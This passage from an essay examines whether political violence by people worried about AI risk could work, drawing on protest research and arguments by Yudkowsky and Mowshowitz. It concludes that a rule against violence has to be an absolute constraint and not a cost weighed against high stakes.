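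Other results fit Yudkowsky's argument less well. Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands found that local support for spending on public schools rose after the 1992 Los Angeles riot (*Can Violent Protest Change Local Policy Support?*, 2019). Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg ran two online experiments with 2,772 people (*Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions*, 2022). Participants who read about a radical group in the animal rights or climate movement became more favourable to a moderate group in the same movement, apparently because the moderate group looked reasonable by comparison. The experiments measured attitudes shortly after reading and did not test whether real violence changes a law. A riot by thousands of people also differs from one man's attack on a house.

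Readers of Yudkowsky's essay argued about the same evidence. One had reviewed the literature on protests and was 80% confident that violent ones don't work, but only 40% confident that they backfire. Another replied that researchers have little incentive to publish findings that violent protests work, and that successful movements tend to hide or excuse their violence. He mentioned the Weather Underground, an American group that carried out bombings in the 1970s, some of whose members later had prestigious careers. A third reader pointed out that their careers don't show the bombings advanced the group's aims.

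Overall, the evidence supports the claim that violence by individuals rarely achieves its political aim. It doesn't show that violence never helps a cause, and people looking for exceptions can find them.

### If violence did work

The reply that violence is ineffective holds only while that is true. A critic Mowshowitz quotes made this objection to Yudkowsky, saying his only logical reasons against smaller acts of violence were that they wouldn't work as well. Another version of the objection is that anyone who rejects violence as useless, without also calling it immoral, would commit it if it were useful.

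Mowshowitz considers this perhaps the worst argument in the dispute. He says people stress that violence doesn't work because that is less obvious than its immorality, which nearly everyone already accepts. Yudkowsky similarly explains that he could reply that people who fear AI may have morals, but some readers would find that unconvincing, while the practical argument applies to everyone. Leaving out the moral reason is therefore weak evidence that someone doesn't hold it. Yudkowsky had already defended rules that hold "even if it's the right thing to do" in his 2008 essay on ethical injunctions.

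Mowshowitz writes that political violence "would be immoral even if it were effective", and the only exception he allows is the state's enforcement of the law. He and Yudkowsky recommend the same conduct now, but their stated reasons would lead to different conduct if a believer came to think an attack would succeed. She would lose her reason to refrain if it had been only that an attack would fail, but not if she had already ruled out violence.

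This is the dispute between the commenter and Roy with real people at risk. The commenter could treat "violence is wrong even if it works" as a large penalty, but high enough stakes outweigh any fixed penalty, as they did for the engineer. Suppose someone considers an attack as bad as a million deaths. With 8 billion lives at stake, she would go ahead if she thought it reduced the risk of extinction by more than one in 8,000. Nobody can estimate the effect of an attack that precisely, so the norm has to be a constraint if it is to stop her.

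People who want faster progress in AI can use the same reasoning. Mowshowitz reports that some of them have called for violence against their opponents, arguing that AI will cure diseases and so anyone who delays it is a murderer. Nobody is safe if each side may use force whenever it judges the stakes to be high enough, which was Alexander's reason for a rule against assassination.

A believer who thinks violence is useless will refrain from it, and so will one who thinks it is forbidden. A critic therefore can't conclude from a believer's restraint that her belief is insincere.

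Taken literally, the unconditional norm would condemn even an armed uprising against a tyrant. Several readers objected that many states began in violent revolt, and one cited the English Parliament's war against Charles I, in which Parliament claimed to be defending laws that the king had broken. A narrower norm could apply only where courts and elections work, but it would share the weakness of Alexander's exception for collapsed norms, because someone who expects everyone to die soon may be too ready to decide that courts and elections don't work.
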